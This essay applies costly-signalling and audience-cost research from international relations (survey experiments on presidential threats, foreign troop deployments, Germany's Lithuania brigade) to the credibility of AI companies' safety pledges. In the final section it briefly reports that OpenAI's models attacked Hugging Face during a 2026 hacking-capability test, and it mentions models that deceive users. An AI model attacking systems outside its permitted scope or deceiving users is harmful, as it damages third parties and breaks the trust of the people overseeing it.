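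Sorg's *Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons* offers less support for this worry in the American case. The pattern of American deployments fits a wish to reassure allies and project power, but not a wish to deter attacks on them. Danger to the hosts is therefore less likely to have hidden a deterrent effect. The pattern also means the United States may have aimed many of these signals at its allies, so they may be a poor guide to what a signal designed for an attacker could achieve.

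A separate dataset on military threats is consistent with the alliance study. Post's *Strength in Signals* (2014) compared shows of force on land, at sea and in the air, which differ in how much they cost up front and how far they tie a state's hands. Targets complied more often if the show of force tied the sender's hands at all, but larger sunk costs made no difference to the outcome. The study is a master's thesis that Sechser supervised, so it is not fully independent support.

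Tying hands may still fail to deter an attacker who has little to fear from the response. A government sometimes stations a small *tripwire* force in an ally's territory, too weak to stop an invasion, on the theory that it would have to respond if its own soldiers died. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that these deployments do not deter aggression, and that a government sending troops as a deterrent should send enough to shift the local balance of power. On this view, deterrence theorists have focused too much on whether a state is willing to carry out its threat and too little on whether it is able to.

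## Audience costs and the evidence that the public imposes them

A government can tie its hands only if it will suffer for breaking its word. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that the government's own public can punish it. Voters who hear a leader threaten war may turn against that leader for backing down, and an opponent who knows this has more reason to believe the threat. Fearon called the leader's loss an *audience cost*.

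Only part of the public's anger counts as an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon separated what a leader loses by giving up the thing in dispute from what they lose in addition because they had publicly threatened to fight for it. If an AI company releases a dangerous model, people may be angry about the danger. The audience cost is any further anger they feel because the company had promised not to release it.

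In Fearon's model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Suppose each leader would lose 45 in a war, and each day adds 10 to the first leader's audience cost and 5 to the second's. On the fourth day the first leader would still rather back down and lose 40 than fight. On the fifth day she would lose 50 by backing down, so she would fight. The second leader would lose only 25 by backing down that day, so he gives way if he realises that she will fight.

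The first leader wins this contest because her public is harsher, even though her army is no stronger. If both leaders pass the point of no return before either realises that the other has, they go to war. In the full model, neither leader knows how bad a war would be for the other, and each learns about it from how long the other holds out. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because voters can remove a leader who backs down.

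The argument holds only if people notice the original statement, recognise that the leader has gone back on it, and mind enough to want to punish the leader. They also need some way of doing so, such as a vote. The opponent has to understand all this too, or the threat will be no more persuasive than cheap talk.

Counting how many leaders lose office after backing down is a poor test of audience costs, because leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid backing down or never make the threat. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), a research summary from the *American Journal of Political Science*, notes that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Broken company pledges raise the same problem, because the companies that break them may be the ones that expected little punishment.

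### Experiments with imaginary presidents

The political scientist Michael Tomz avoided this problem in 2007 by inventing a crisis and varying at random what the president did. Americans taking a survey read that one country had invaded another. For some of them, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. For others, the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the empty threat. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that the difference was 16 percentage points.

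Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, tested whether a president can make the penalty larger by choosing different words. In 2006 they ran an experiment with 10,400 Americans, each of whom read one version of a story. A foreign government massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and eventually invaded, and the president never sent troops. The versions differed in what the president had said beforehand:

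| What the president had said | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | 40% | 25% |
| The United States will not tolerate the invasion | 25% | 46% |
| The US military will protect the smaller country | 16% | 61% |

Backing down from the vague threat lowered the president's approval by 15 points, and backing down from the specific one lowered it by 24. Tomz had found that adding a show of force to a threat did not change the penalty, so a threat's wording may matter more than military movements.

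Their second experiment, with 2,500 people in 2008, covered every way the crisis could end. Only 24% approved of a president who made the specific threat and backed down, compared with 35% for one who stayed out from the start. A president who carried out the threat and won the war had 55% approval. One who fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 American troops and failed to drive the invader out still had 40%.

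If presidents cared only about approval, those figures would meet the condition for tied hands, because a president would lose more approval by backing down than by fighting and losing a war. This evidence is stronger than the evidence behind Sawada and colleagues' doubt that real audience costs are usually large enough to commit a leader. But the respondents were only reading a short story, and voters who had lived through a year of failed fighting might be much less forgiving of the president who started it.

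### Breaking a promise to stay out

A promise to stay out of a war is a promise of restraint, like an AI safety pledge, and political leaders have broken some famous promises of this kind. In his 1861 inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln said there would be no invasion of the South, but by the end of June he was holding councils to authorise an attack in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then led the country into it.

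Levy and colleagues tested whether the public also punishes a leader who promises peace and then goes to war. If people dislike inconsistency for its own sake, they should object to this just as they object to a leader who threatens war and does nothing. In the summer of 2014, the researchers gave 2,226 Americans a story much like Tomz's and added versions in which the president did send troops.

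When the United States stayed out, 51% approved of a president who had promised to stay out from the start, but only 29% approved of one who had threatened to intervene. When the United States went in, 53% approved of a president who had threatened to intervene, and 41% approved of one who had promised to stay out. Breaking the threat lowered approval by 22 points, and breaking the promise to stay out lowered it by 12. The second estimate is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19 points.

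Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. People were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who broke a promise to stay out had learned something new. The promise was also less precise than the threat. The president had threatened to send troops "if the attack continued", so readers could easily tell when the president was supposed to act. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and some readers may have taken it to mean staying out for now. The experiment did not vary the wording of the promise, so this second explanation is a guess, though it fits Trager and Vavreck's result for threats.

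Backing down from a threat increased the share of people who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points, while breaking a promise to stay out increased it by only 8. In both cases, the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe the president in future rose by more than 30 points. A company that broke a safety pledge might similarly keep most of its approval but find that nobody relied on its next pledge.

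Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. People again punished the president for an empty threat, but a president who broke a promise to stay out did no worse than one who had been consistent. The public may have cared less about such promises in 2021 than in 2014, or the original result may have been partly luck. Either way, the evidence that the public punishes broken promises of restraint is much less consistent than the evidence that it punishes empty threats, which is a concern for anyone relying on the public to enforce such promises.

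### What the public is punishing

The standard experiment compares a president who stays out with one who makes a threat and then backs down. The second president differs from the first both in making a threat and in breaking it. Someone who thinks the United States should not threaten other countries will therefore prefer the first president even if they don't care about consistency.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for making a threat a *belligerence cost* and the penalty for going back on it an *inconsistency cost*. They ran an experiment to separate the two and concluded that people punish leaders for both, and that the balance depends on who the leader's supporters are. A leader with dovish supporters might lose their approval by making a threat and lose little more by dropping it.

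In Levy and colleagues' data, people approved of a president who threatened and then fought about as much as one who stayed out, so there is no obvious sign of a belligerence cost. Doves could still have imposed one, though, if hawks liked the threat and the fighting enough to offset it in the average.

A promise to hold back an AI model doesn't threaten anyone. If part of the penalty in the threat experiments is for belligerence, a company that breaks a safety pledge won't face that part, and the figures of 16 to 24 points overstate its likely penalty.

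People may also punish a leader who backs down because backing down makes the leader look incompetent. Of Tomz's respondents who disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% if we exclude those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) goes further and questions whether the earlier experiments support the idea that voters are defending their country's reputation.

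A public that punishes incompetence will still deter some broken promises. But it will be lenient with a leader who seems to have broken a promise for a good reason, and may even think more highly of them.

### Whether the other side expects punishment

An audience cost that the opponent doesn't know about can still make a leader carry out a threat, but it can't make the opponent believe the threat beforehand. Receivers in Quek's games mostly ignored sunk costs, so they might ignore audience costs too.

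Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this with Americans as the target of the threat. In October 2025, they gave 1,404 people a story in which a foreign country objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. The country's leader threatened to remove the base by force in some versions and made no threat in others. The country never attacked. The researchers then asked how the people of that country would feel about their leader.

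The share of respondents who expected a leader's own people to approve of the leader was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat than when there had been no threat. This result is more encouraging than Quek's, but Takei and colleagues asked people directly about the foreign leader's approval. A government in a crisis gets no such prompt to consider the other side's voters, so its task is more like that of Quek's receivers.

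Some versions described the foreign country as a democracy and others as a dictatorship, but this made almost no difference. Respondents expected a democratic leader to lose 27.1 points for an empty threat and a dictator to lose 30.0. Before learning how the story ended, they also judged an attack to be more likely if the leader had made a threat, by about 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship. Fearon's argument implies a larger effect for democracies. The respondents may have been right not to expect one, since Takei and colleagues cite experiments in China and Russia that suggest audience costs exist there too. But they may also have considered only whether people would disapprove, and not what those people could do about it.

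### Looking for audience costs in real crises

People in these experiments learn within a minute or so what the president promised and what he or she did. Real voters get this information over weeks, mixed with other news and the government's account of events. Snyder and Borghard think the experiments therefore draw more attention to the broken threat than real news coverage would. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, concentrating on democracies that had threatened authoritarian states.

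The most convincing evidence of audience costs would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear case of this. They found that audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, but in those the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. Such a public would be angry with a leader who backed down even without a threat, so it is difficult to tell how much of its anger is an audience cost.

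Britain's confrontation with France at Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898 shows the difficulty. The British public was already furious with France, and hardliners in the cabinet were already pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. During the crisis his government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which made it harder to retreat and so looks like a clear case of hand-tying. Snyder and Borghard argue that the existing pressure explains why Salisbury published the letters, so the audience cost adds little to the explanation.

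Leaders also seldom make threats clear enough for the public to hold them to. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a leader to fight over something they had not already been committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" because they wanted to learn how determined the other side was before deciding what to do, and a clear ultimatum would have taken that choice away. When they did issue one, they had almost always decided to fight already.

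The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similarly sceptical conclusions in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He looked for signs that the opponent understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. Takei and colleagues report that he found little evidence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave much thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis ought to be a good case for audience costs, because President Kennedy announced a blockade on national television.

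Trachtenberg's findings are limited because he studied crises that ended peacefully. In Fearon's model, wars happen when both leaders have locked themselves in, so these cases leave out the crises where audience costs did the most harm. Slantchev, in a published reply, also objects that part of Trachtenberg's criticism addresses a claim that isn't in the theory, which doesn't specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. Snyder and Borghard, however, think Fearon's 1994 article does predict that democracies will have the advantage.

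Leaders' preference for vague threats may even support the theory, since a leader with nothing to fear from the public would have less reason to be careful. But leaders might also be vague because they think it unwise to rule out options, as Snyder and Borghard believe, and the historical record may not show which motive mattered more.

Statistical studies haven't settled the question. Snyder and Borghard cite one direct test, from 2000, which suggests that democratic leaders don't suffer extra punishment because of audience costs. They also cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, which found that the standard databases mostly contain disputes in which nobody made a relevant threat. Trager and Vavreck mention a 2004 study which found that democratic leaders who won wars could expect to stay in office no longer than those who lost them. If voters don't reliably remove a leader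 for losing a war, they may not remove one for making an empty threat. Leaders also choose which crises to enter, which makes the results of all these studies harder to interpret.

The experiments and the histories conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments test how people react to an unmistakable breach, which the histories suggest people rarely see.

### Excuses that work

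A leader who breaks a promise can also tell the public why. In some versions of Levy and colleagues' story, the president changed course after receiving new information about whether intervening was in America's interests, and military experts agreed with the decision. The table shows how much this reduced the public's disapproval.

| What the president did | Approval with no explanation | Approval with new information | Approval of a president who took the same final action without reversing |
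|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened | 41% | 51% | 53% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out lost almost no popularity after giving a good explanation. A president who backed down from a threat and explained why was more popular than one who had never made the threat. In an earlier experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a difference in the same direction, 39% against 33%, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

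Explaining the decision to back down doesn't always reduce the penalty. In one version of Trager and Vavreck's story, the president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and promised to use diplomacy instead, but the penalty was no smaller. The most likely reason is that their respondents had only the president's word for it, while Levy and colleagues told theirs that the new information existed and that experts agreed. But this can't be the only reason, because *Is There a Trump Effect* found that a president could reduce the penalty just by saying that backing down was in America's interest. Even people who opposed the president accepted this justification.

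Punishing leaders regardless of their reasons would not necessarily be better. The Reagan administration once backed away from a threat against Nicaragua when it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. Punishing that decision would have encouraged the government to act on a mistake. But a leader who simply lost their nerve will offer the same kind of explanation, and the public often can't check it.

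AI companies can easily use such explanations. Their field changes every month, so a company that wants to drop a safety pledge can nearly always point to something new, such as a rival's progress or a better safeguard.

Snyder and Borghard list several other ways for a leader to back out of a threat. The leader can argue that the threat did not quite cover what the opponent did, or that a milder step, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics, counts as carrying out the threat. Leaders can also say they are yielding to a neutral party rather than to the opponent.

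An opponent sometimes makes it easier for a leader to back down by promising to ask for nothing more, which lets the leader present the loss as small and final. Hitler offered this kind of reassurance when he called a territorial claim his last demand. A company that dropped a safety pledge would get similar help if a regulator announced that the new model looked safe.

The experiments described here all concern military force, and trade threats probably work differently. Importers and shoppers in the country that imposes a tariff pay part of it. If a president threatens a tariff and then drops it, many of the people who might object to the broken threat will be glad to avoid higher prices. The retreat is also easier to disguise, because a government can delay a tariff, lower it or exempt some goods in return for a small concession.

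In these respects an AI safety pledge looks more like a trade threat than a military threat. The customers who could punish a company for releasing a model early are often the people who wanted to use it, and the company can release the model in stages.

### The penalty a promiser should expect

The penalty a promiser expects depends on whether people would accept its excuse, as well as on whether they would notice the breach. It is roughly

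expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the audience judges it a breach × loss if it does.

The experiments are mainly evidence about the last term. Respondents always knew what the president had said and done, so detection was certain, and in most versions the breach was hard to dispute. Approval points also don't translate directly into money, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

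Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking a pledge, but would lose 400 in customers, staff and goodwill if the public concluded that it had broken its word. Outsiders have an even chance of finding out what it did. If the pledge is vague, or the company has a good excuse, there may be only a 0.4 chance that people who find out will call it a breach. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 400 = 80, which is less than the gain of 100, so the company breaks the pledge.

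If the pledge is so clear that the chance of being found out rises to 90%, the expected penalty is 180 and the company keeps its word, even though the public is no angrier about broken promises and no better at detecting them. With the vague pledge, the company would keep its word only if the loss from being found out were more than 500, or if the chance of being found out were above 62%.

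## Installment and reducible costs, and how people judge each kind of signal

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately and cannot recover it, but bears a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. Quek treats these two differences as separate, which gives four possible combinations, two of which Fearon had named.

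| | Cost does not depend on keeping the promise | Cost depends on keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when sending the signal | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An *installment cost* is one the sender will pay over time whether or not it keeps its promise. A *reducible cost* is one the sender pays up front and recovers, in whole or in part, if it keeps its promise.

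Suppose a government threatens war over a province and attaches a cost of 10 to the threat. The next table shows how much of the 10 the government ends up losing, excluding the cost of the war itself and assuming a reducible cost is fully recoverable.

| What happens | Sunk | Installment | Tied hands | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other side gives way | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The government fights | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
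| The government backs down | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With tied hands or a reducible cost, the government loses 10 more by backing down than by fighting, so it has a new reason to carry out its threat. An installment cost, like a sunk cost, adds no such reason and can only affect what others believe about the government.

### The upkeep of a foreign base

Quek's main example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the upkeep continues for as long as the weapons stay. Quek estimates that a NATO base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. That figure probably overstates the signal, because Quek divided the cost of the whole American arsenal among its warheads, and the United States would pay much of that even if it kept the weapons at home. Keeping weapons abroad also carries the risk of an accident or of losing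 control of one, which other countries may notice more than the budget.

Sometimes the sender can't stop paying, for example because dismantling the base would cost more than maintaining it. If it can stop, an insincere sender may be able to afford the signal. Suppose the upkeep is 10 a year for ten years, and a government that has no intention of defending its ally would gain 40 from appearing committed for three years. It wouldn't open the base if it had to pay the full 100, but if it can close the base after three years, it pays only 30 and gains 10 overall.

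A promise to keep paying can therefore be doubted like any other promise, and Quek concludes that the sender may need to tie its hands to make it believable. The US Congress tried something like this for American troops in Europe by setting a floor of 76,000, but only as a condition on funds for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. By then the Pentagon was considering options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 troops there, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). A floor that Congress has to renew every year does little to guarantee ten years of payments.

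Payments that the sender can stop may even make the original promise harder to keep. A government saves the upkeep of the base if it abandons its ally, which gives it one more reason to do so.

Installments have an advantage over a single payment because each one provides fresh evidence. A government that is still paying in the eighth year probably still cares about its ally, whereas a large sum spent eight years ago is weak evidence about the present government. But the end of payments is harder to interpret. In an appendix, Quek sketches a model in which a sincere sender pays until it has convinced everyone and then stops, because further payments would achieve nothing.

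### Paying for part of a war in advance

A government can create a reducible cost by buying some of what it would need for a war in advance. Suppose the prospect of winning is worth 80 to it and fighting would cost 100, so it would rather back down. It then spends 30 on ammunition and field hospitals that it would otherwise have bought during the war. Fighting would now cost only another 70, so it prefers to fight, even though its chance of winning hasn't changed.

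The supplies reduce what the government still has to pay, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy. They would stop working as a signal if the government could resell them at full price, because backing down would then also recover the money.

Quek describes two other ways to recover the cost. Bomb shelters and evacuations reduce the damage a war would do, even if they don't help win it. A leader who raises taxes to pay for defence loses popularity, but may regain it if war breaks out and voters decide the leader was right.

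President Kennedy sent a signal of this kind during the Cuban missile crisis. When he announced the naval blockade on October 22, 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, its base in Cuba. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received this report just before he wrote the letter of October 26 proposing a settlement. The same batch of intelligence included news that American forces had moved to a higher state of alert and a journalist's leak that the United States was about to intervene, so it is difficult to say how much the hospital report mattered.

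Reducible costs can be a cheaper way to show resolve than burning money. In one example from Sawada and colleagues, two thirds of challengers would stay out if they were sure of a fight. A resolved defender then has to burn about 53 to stop an unresolved one from copying it. If the payment is fully reducible, the resolved defender recovers it in the third of cases where it has to fight, so the signal costs it about 36 on average. An unresolved defender would back down and recover nothing, so it still has no reason to copy. The chance of war is the same as with burned money, and lower than when a large penalty for backing down makes unresolved defenders fight.

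A threat costs the government more if it succeeds than if it fails, because when the other side gives way there is no war and the government never recovers its money. A promise of restraint doesn't have this problem. A tenant who leaves the flat undamaged gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

### How 1,707 Americans judged the four signals

On December 5 and 6, 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person took part in only one experiment. They read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed. Quek turned the answers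 into a credibility score from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat significantly more credible than a free threat when the cost was sunk (p < 0.001), tied to backing down (p = 0.035) or reducible (p < 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cost had no effect. For installments, the difference between 0 and 10 was not significant (p = 0.147). The difference between 2 and 10 was significant (p = 0.040), but Quek made twelve such comparisons, and one result at that level could easily be luck. The evidence that installments make a threat more credible is therefore weak. Respondents may have discounted future payments or doubted that X would make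 them.

Quek's main finding is that a cost of 2 helped only when it was reducible, raising the score from 3.11 to 4.04 (p < 0.001). For the other three kinds of cost, a threat with a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than a free one. None of these drops is significant alone, and combining the three p-values gives about 0.06. Their direction fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Respondents had seen the whole scale, so they knew X could have chosen a much higher cost.

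The weakness of small costs may also help explain why receivers in Quek's earlier games ignored a sunk payment of 2 points, even though it was large enough to deter a bluffer. Perhaps people judge a cost by how large it looks rather than by asking who would pay it.

### Doubts about the reducible-cost result

With a cost of 0, X pays nothing in any of the experiments, so all four scores in that column should be about the same. They range from 3.11 for reducible costs to 4.45 for tied hands. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four experiments. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the most likely cause of the gap is the wording.

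In the tied-hands version, respondents read that X "will pay a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat". Some may have thought the war itself would cost X nothing, which would make the threat easy to believe. In the reducible version, they read that X "gets back a value of 0" if it fulfils the threat, which could suggest that X had nothing to gain by fighting.

The special advantage of reducible costs comes largely from their low starting score. At a cost of 2, reducible costs score 4.04 and tied hands score 4.18, and at a cost of 10 they score 4.95 and 4.91. The scores are close, as the payoffs would suggest, because a fully reducible cost and an equal penalty for backing down add the same amount to the incentive to fight. The experiments are better evidence that both kinds of cost work when they are large than that small reducible costs are unusually effective.

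The vignette also left out most of what a real government would consider. Respondents did not know how much X wanted the territory or what a war would cost it, so they could not judge whether a cost of 10 was large enough to matter. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues reran three well-known political science experiments with different amounts of detail. Telling people that a scenario was hypothetical made no real difference, but adding context made the effects smaller, apparently because people were less able to recall what the experimenters had varied. Brutger and colleagues recommend sparse designs for showing that an effect exists and richer ones for learning how much it matters. Quek's design is very sparse, so the effects would probably be smaller in a real crisis.

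Using unnamed countries also removes the influence of people's existing attitudes. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied signals involving Iran and found that these attitudes shaped how people interpreted the signals. An American who distrusts a government may explain away a costly signal that would persuade them if it came from an unnamed country.

Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that sunk costs and tied hands affected the judgments of Israeli parliamentarians as well as those of the public, which makes the use of online respondents less of a concern. However, the researchers did not test installment or reducible costs. Quek's respondents also judged a threat of war, and people may assess a promise of restraint differently.

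### Germany's brigade in Lithuania

Most real signals carry several kinds of cost. Quek recommends splitting such a signal into parts and asking the two questions about each part. Asking who bears the costs is also useful.

Germany is moving a tank brigade to Lithuania to help deter Russia. The brigade will have 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilians and will be the first complete German combat brigade based permanently abroad since the Second World War, according to ABC News' *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year* (2026).

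The most visible cost is the base. The first phase of construction is worth more than €127 million and is nearly complete, and the second will cost about €1.33 billion. In the Bundestag's *Brigade Litauen* (2025), the German government told members of parliament that Lithuania is building the military infrastructure. Much of the cost also isn't sunk. Teige (2026) reports in *Lithuania Plans Ranges for German Brigade* that the price of the second phase includes maintenance and financing, with payments spread over 12.5 years after the handover. Because the base is mostly an installment cost for Lithuania, it is little evidence of Germany's resolve.

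Germany's costs are mainly installments too. It will pay its soldiers foreign-service allowances and rent subsidies, and run German schools and nurseries for their children. It will also pay to run and maintain the shared facilities in proportion to its use of them, under the agreement in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Abkommen vom 13. September 2024* (2025). Most of these payments would stop if the troops went home. The government plans to stay permanently but has said that the deployment depends on the security situation and on developments in NATO and Lithuania, according to the Bundestag's *Zur angekündigten dauerhaften Stationierung einer Brigade der deutschen Bundeswehr in Litauen*. Lithuania has recently seen another ally's troops leave, when more than 1,000 of the American troops stationed there since 2014 left in June 2026 with no immediate replacement.

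Germany has tied its hands to some extent by promising in public to stay. The German defence ministry's article *Lithuania Brigade ready to protect the Baltic region* quotes Chancellor Friedrich Merz as saying in Vilnius, "We will not disappoint Lithuania." Breaking that promise could embarrass him, but the promise doesn't specify a number of troops, so a later government could bring half of them home and argue that it had kept it.

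Germany's commitment also includes a reducible cost. To defend Lithuania, Germany would need to move tanks and ammunition there, and it is paying for some of that now. Having them in place also improves the odds of holding the country, which ties Germany's hands in the way Slantchev described. But Germany could take the tanks home, so it would lose only the cost of moving and installing them, not their full value.

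The cost of raising the brigade is a weaker signal than it seems, because the German army already planned to add a ninth brigade by 2032 and has brought the date forward to 2027. Only the extra expense of raising it five years early and basing it abroad gives Russia evidence of Germany's willingness to defend Lithuania.

Most of Germany's costs also still lie ahead. Daily Baltic's *Germany plans to move most brigade troops to Lithuania in 2027* (2026) reports that the brigade will have about 2,000 personnel by the end of 2026 and close to 5,000 a year later. Russia will learn more from whether the other 3,000 arrive, and how long they stay, than from the brigade's inauguration ceremony in Vilnius.

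## Which costs AI safety pledges carry

Quek devised the four kinds of cost with threats of war in mind. The 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI to help policymakers judge what companies and governments intend to do with it.

In CSET's examples, a company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or sink costs by building expensive testing facilities. Verifying AI systems over a long period brings installment costs. CSET classes spending to make models easier to interpret as a reducible cost.

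Some of the examples fit Quek's definitions poorly. CSET lists licensing requirements as a sunk cost, but if the law makes every developer buy a licence, outsiders can't use licences to tell careful developers from careless ones. Interpretability research is also a poor fit because a company can use it to improve its products, so it may recover the money even if it breaks its safety promises.

### The delayed release of Claude

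Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET interpreted the delay as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because the company gave up possible revenue rather than add to a race.

The delay resembles an installment cost, since Anthropic lost a little more with each month of waiting and could have ended the delay at any time. But the losses stopped when Claude went on sale, so they no longer provide new evidence.

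How much the delay reveals depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by it in 2022. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, so the expected loss may have been far smaller than it looks now. Google also held back its LaMDA chatbot from general release at the time, and with a famous brand to protect, it had good reason to fear embarrassing answers whatever it thought about catastrophic risks.

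Outsiders also had trouble seeing the cost at the time. They would have had to know that Anthropic had a marketable model and was holding it back for safety reasons, and they had only Anthropic's word for the motive. The delay is modest evidence of what the company cared about in 2022 and much weaker evidence of what it would do now, with far more revenue at stake.

### What companies pay today

Besides safety frameworks, AI companies can now show that they take safety seriously by publishing roadmaps, which list safety goals and sometimes dates for reaching them, and periodic risk reports, which assess the dangers of their current models. The table sorts the main practices by the costs they carry. An "indifferent" company is one that cares about its profits but not about harm to others.

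| Practice | Cost, and who bears it | When | Main mechanism | Would an indifferent company pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Staff time; the company also loses trust if it breaks the rules | Mostly on a breach | Tied hands | Yes, if the rules are loose |
| Public roadmap | The company's reputation, if it misses a goal | On the due date | Tied hands | Yes, if it can pick easy goals |
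| Periodic risk report | Staff time, and bad publicity for the company if the news is bad | With each report | Installment | Yes, but it would leave out bad news |
| Security and safeguard spending | The company's money, computing power and research time | At the start, then for as long as the models run | Sunk, installment and sometimes reducible | Only the part that protects its own business |
| Withheld or delayed model | Sales and market lead, for the company and its investors; customers wait longer | Throughout the delay | Installment, then sunk | Only if releasing the model would reduce its profits |
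| Statement by a chief executive | Some of the executive's reputation, if the company acts differently | Later, if anyone notices | Cheap talk or weakly tied hands | Yes |

The last column matters most, because a cost that every company would pay reveals nothing, however large it is.

A company spends little to write a framework, so nearly all of the framework's credibility comes from the penalty for breaking it, and that penalty may never apply. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the advice. Leaders who overrule the group therefore do not break the framework, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

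Some missed roadmap goals are easier for outsiders to detect than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a technical report on the lessons from the attack. It also said it planned to share substantially more about its alignment research in the near future. Outsiders can tell whether the technical report is late, but almost any later publication on alignment would count as sharing more.

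Risk reports are more convincing when they include news the company would rather hide. It is unclear whether a company would want to hide that its model is dangerously good at hacking, because the news may alarm regulators but also advertises the model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with "Critical" hacking abilities, the company also said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. A company gets no such advertising from admitting that its model deceives users.

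Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them, and says that tightening security has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company whose own models had just attacked another firm would want much of this protection anyway, to keep its systems safe and avoid liability for another attack. Monitoring is also mostly an installment cost, and outsiders can't easily see whether the company is still paying it.

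Some safeguard spending is worthwhile only for a company that intends to keep its promise. Suppose a company has promised to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, and expects to lose 60 by waiting. If it spends 20 on safeguards now, waiting will cost only 30, so it comes out 10 ahead. A company that plans to release the model regardless saves nothing by spending the 20. The 20 would be a reducible cost, and spending it also halves the temptation to break the promise, from 60 to 30. But outsiders would need a detailed view of the company's safety budget to recognise such a cost.

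Chief executives' statements carry the lowest costs. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company would act if it felt capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, so outsiders could not show that he had broken his word.

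### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

OpenAI did act that month, and it gave up more by pausing work than it would have by only issuing a statement. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work because of the finding. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of hacking concerns.

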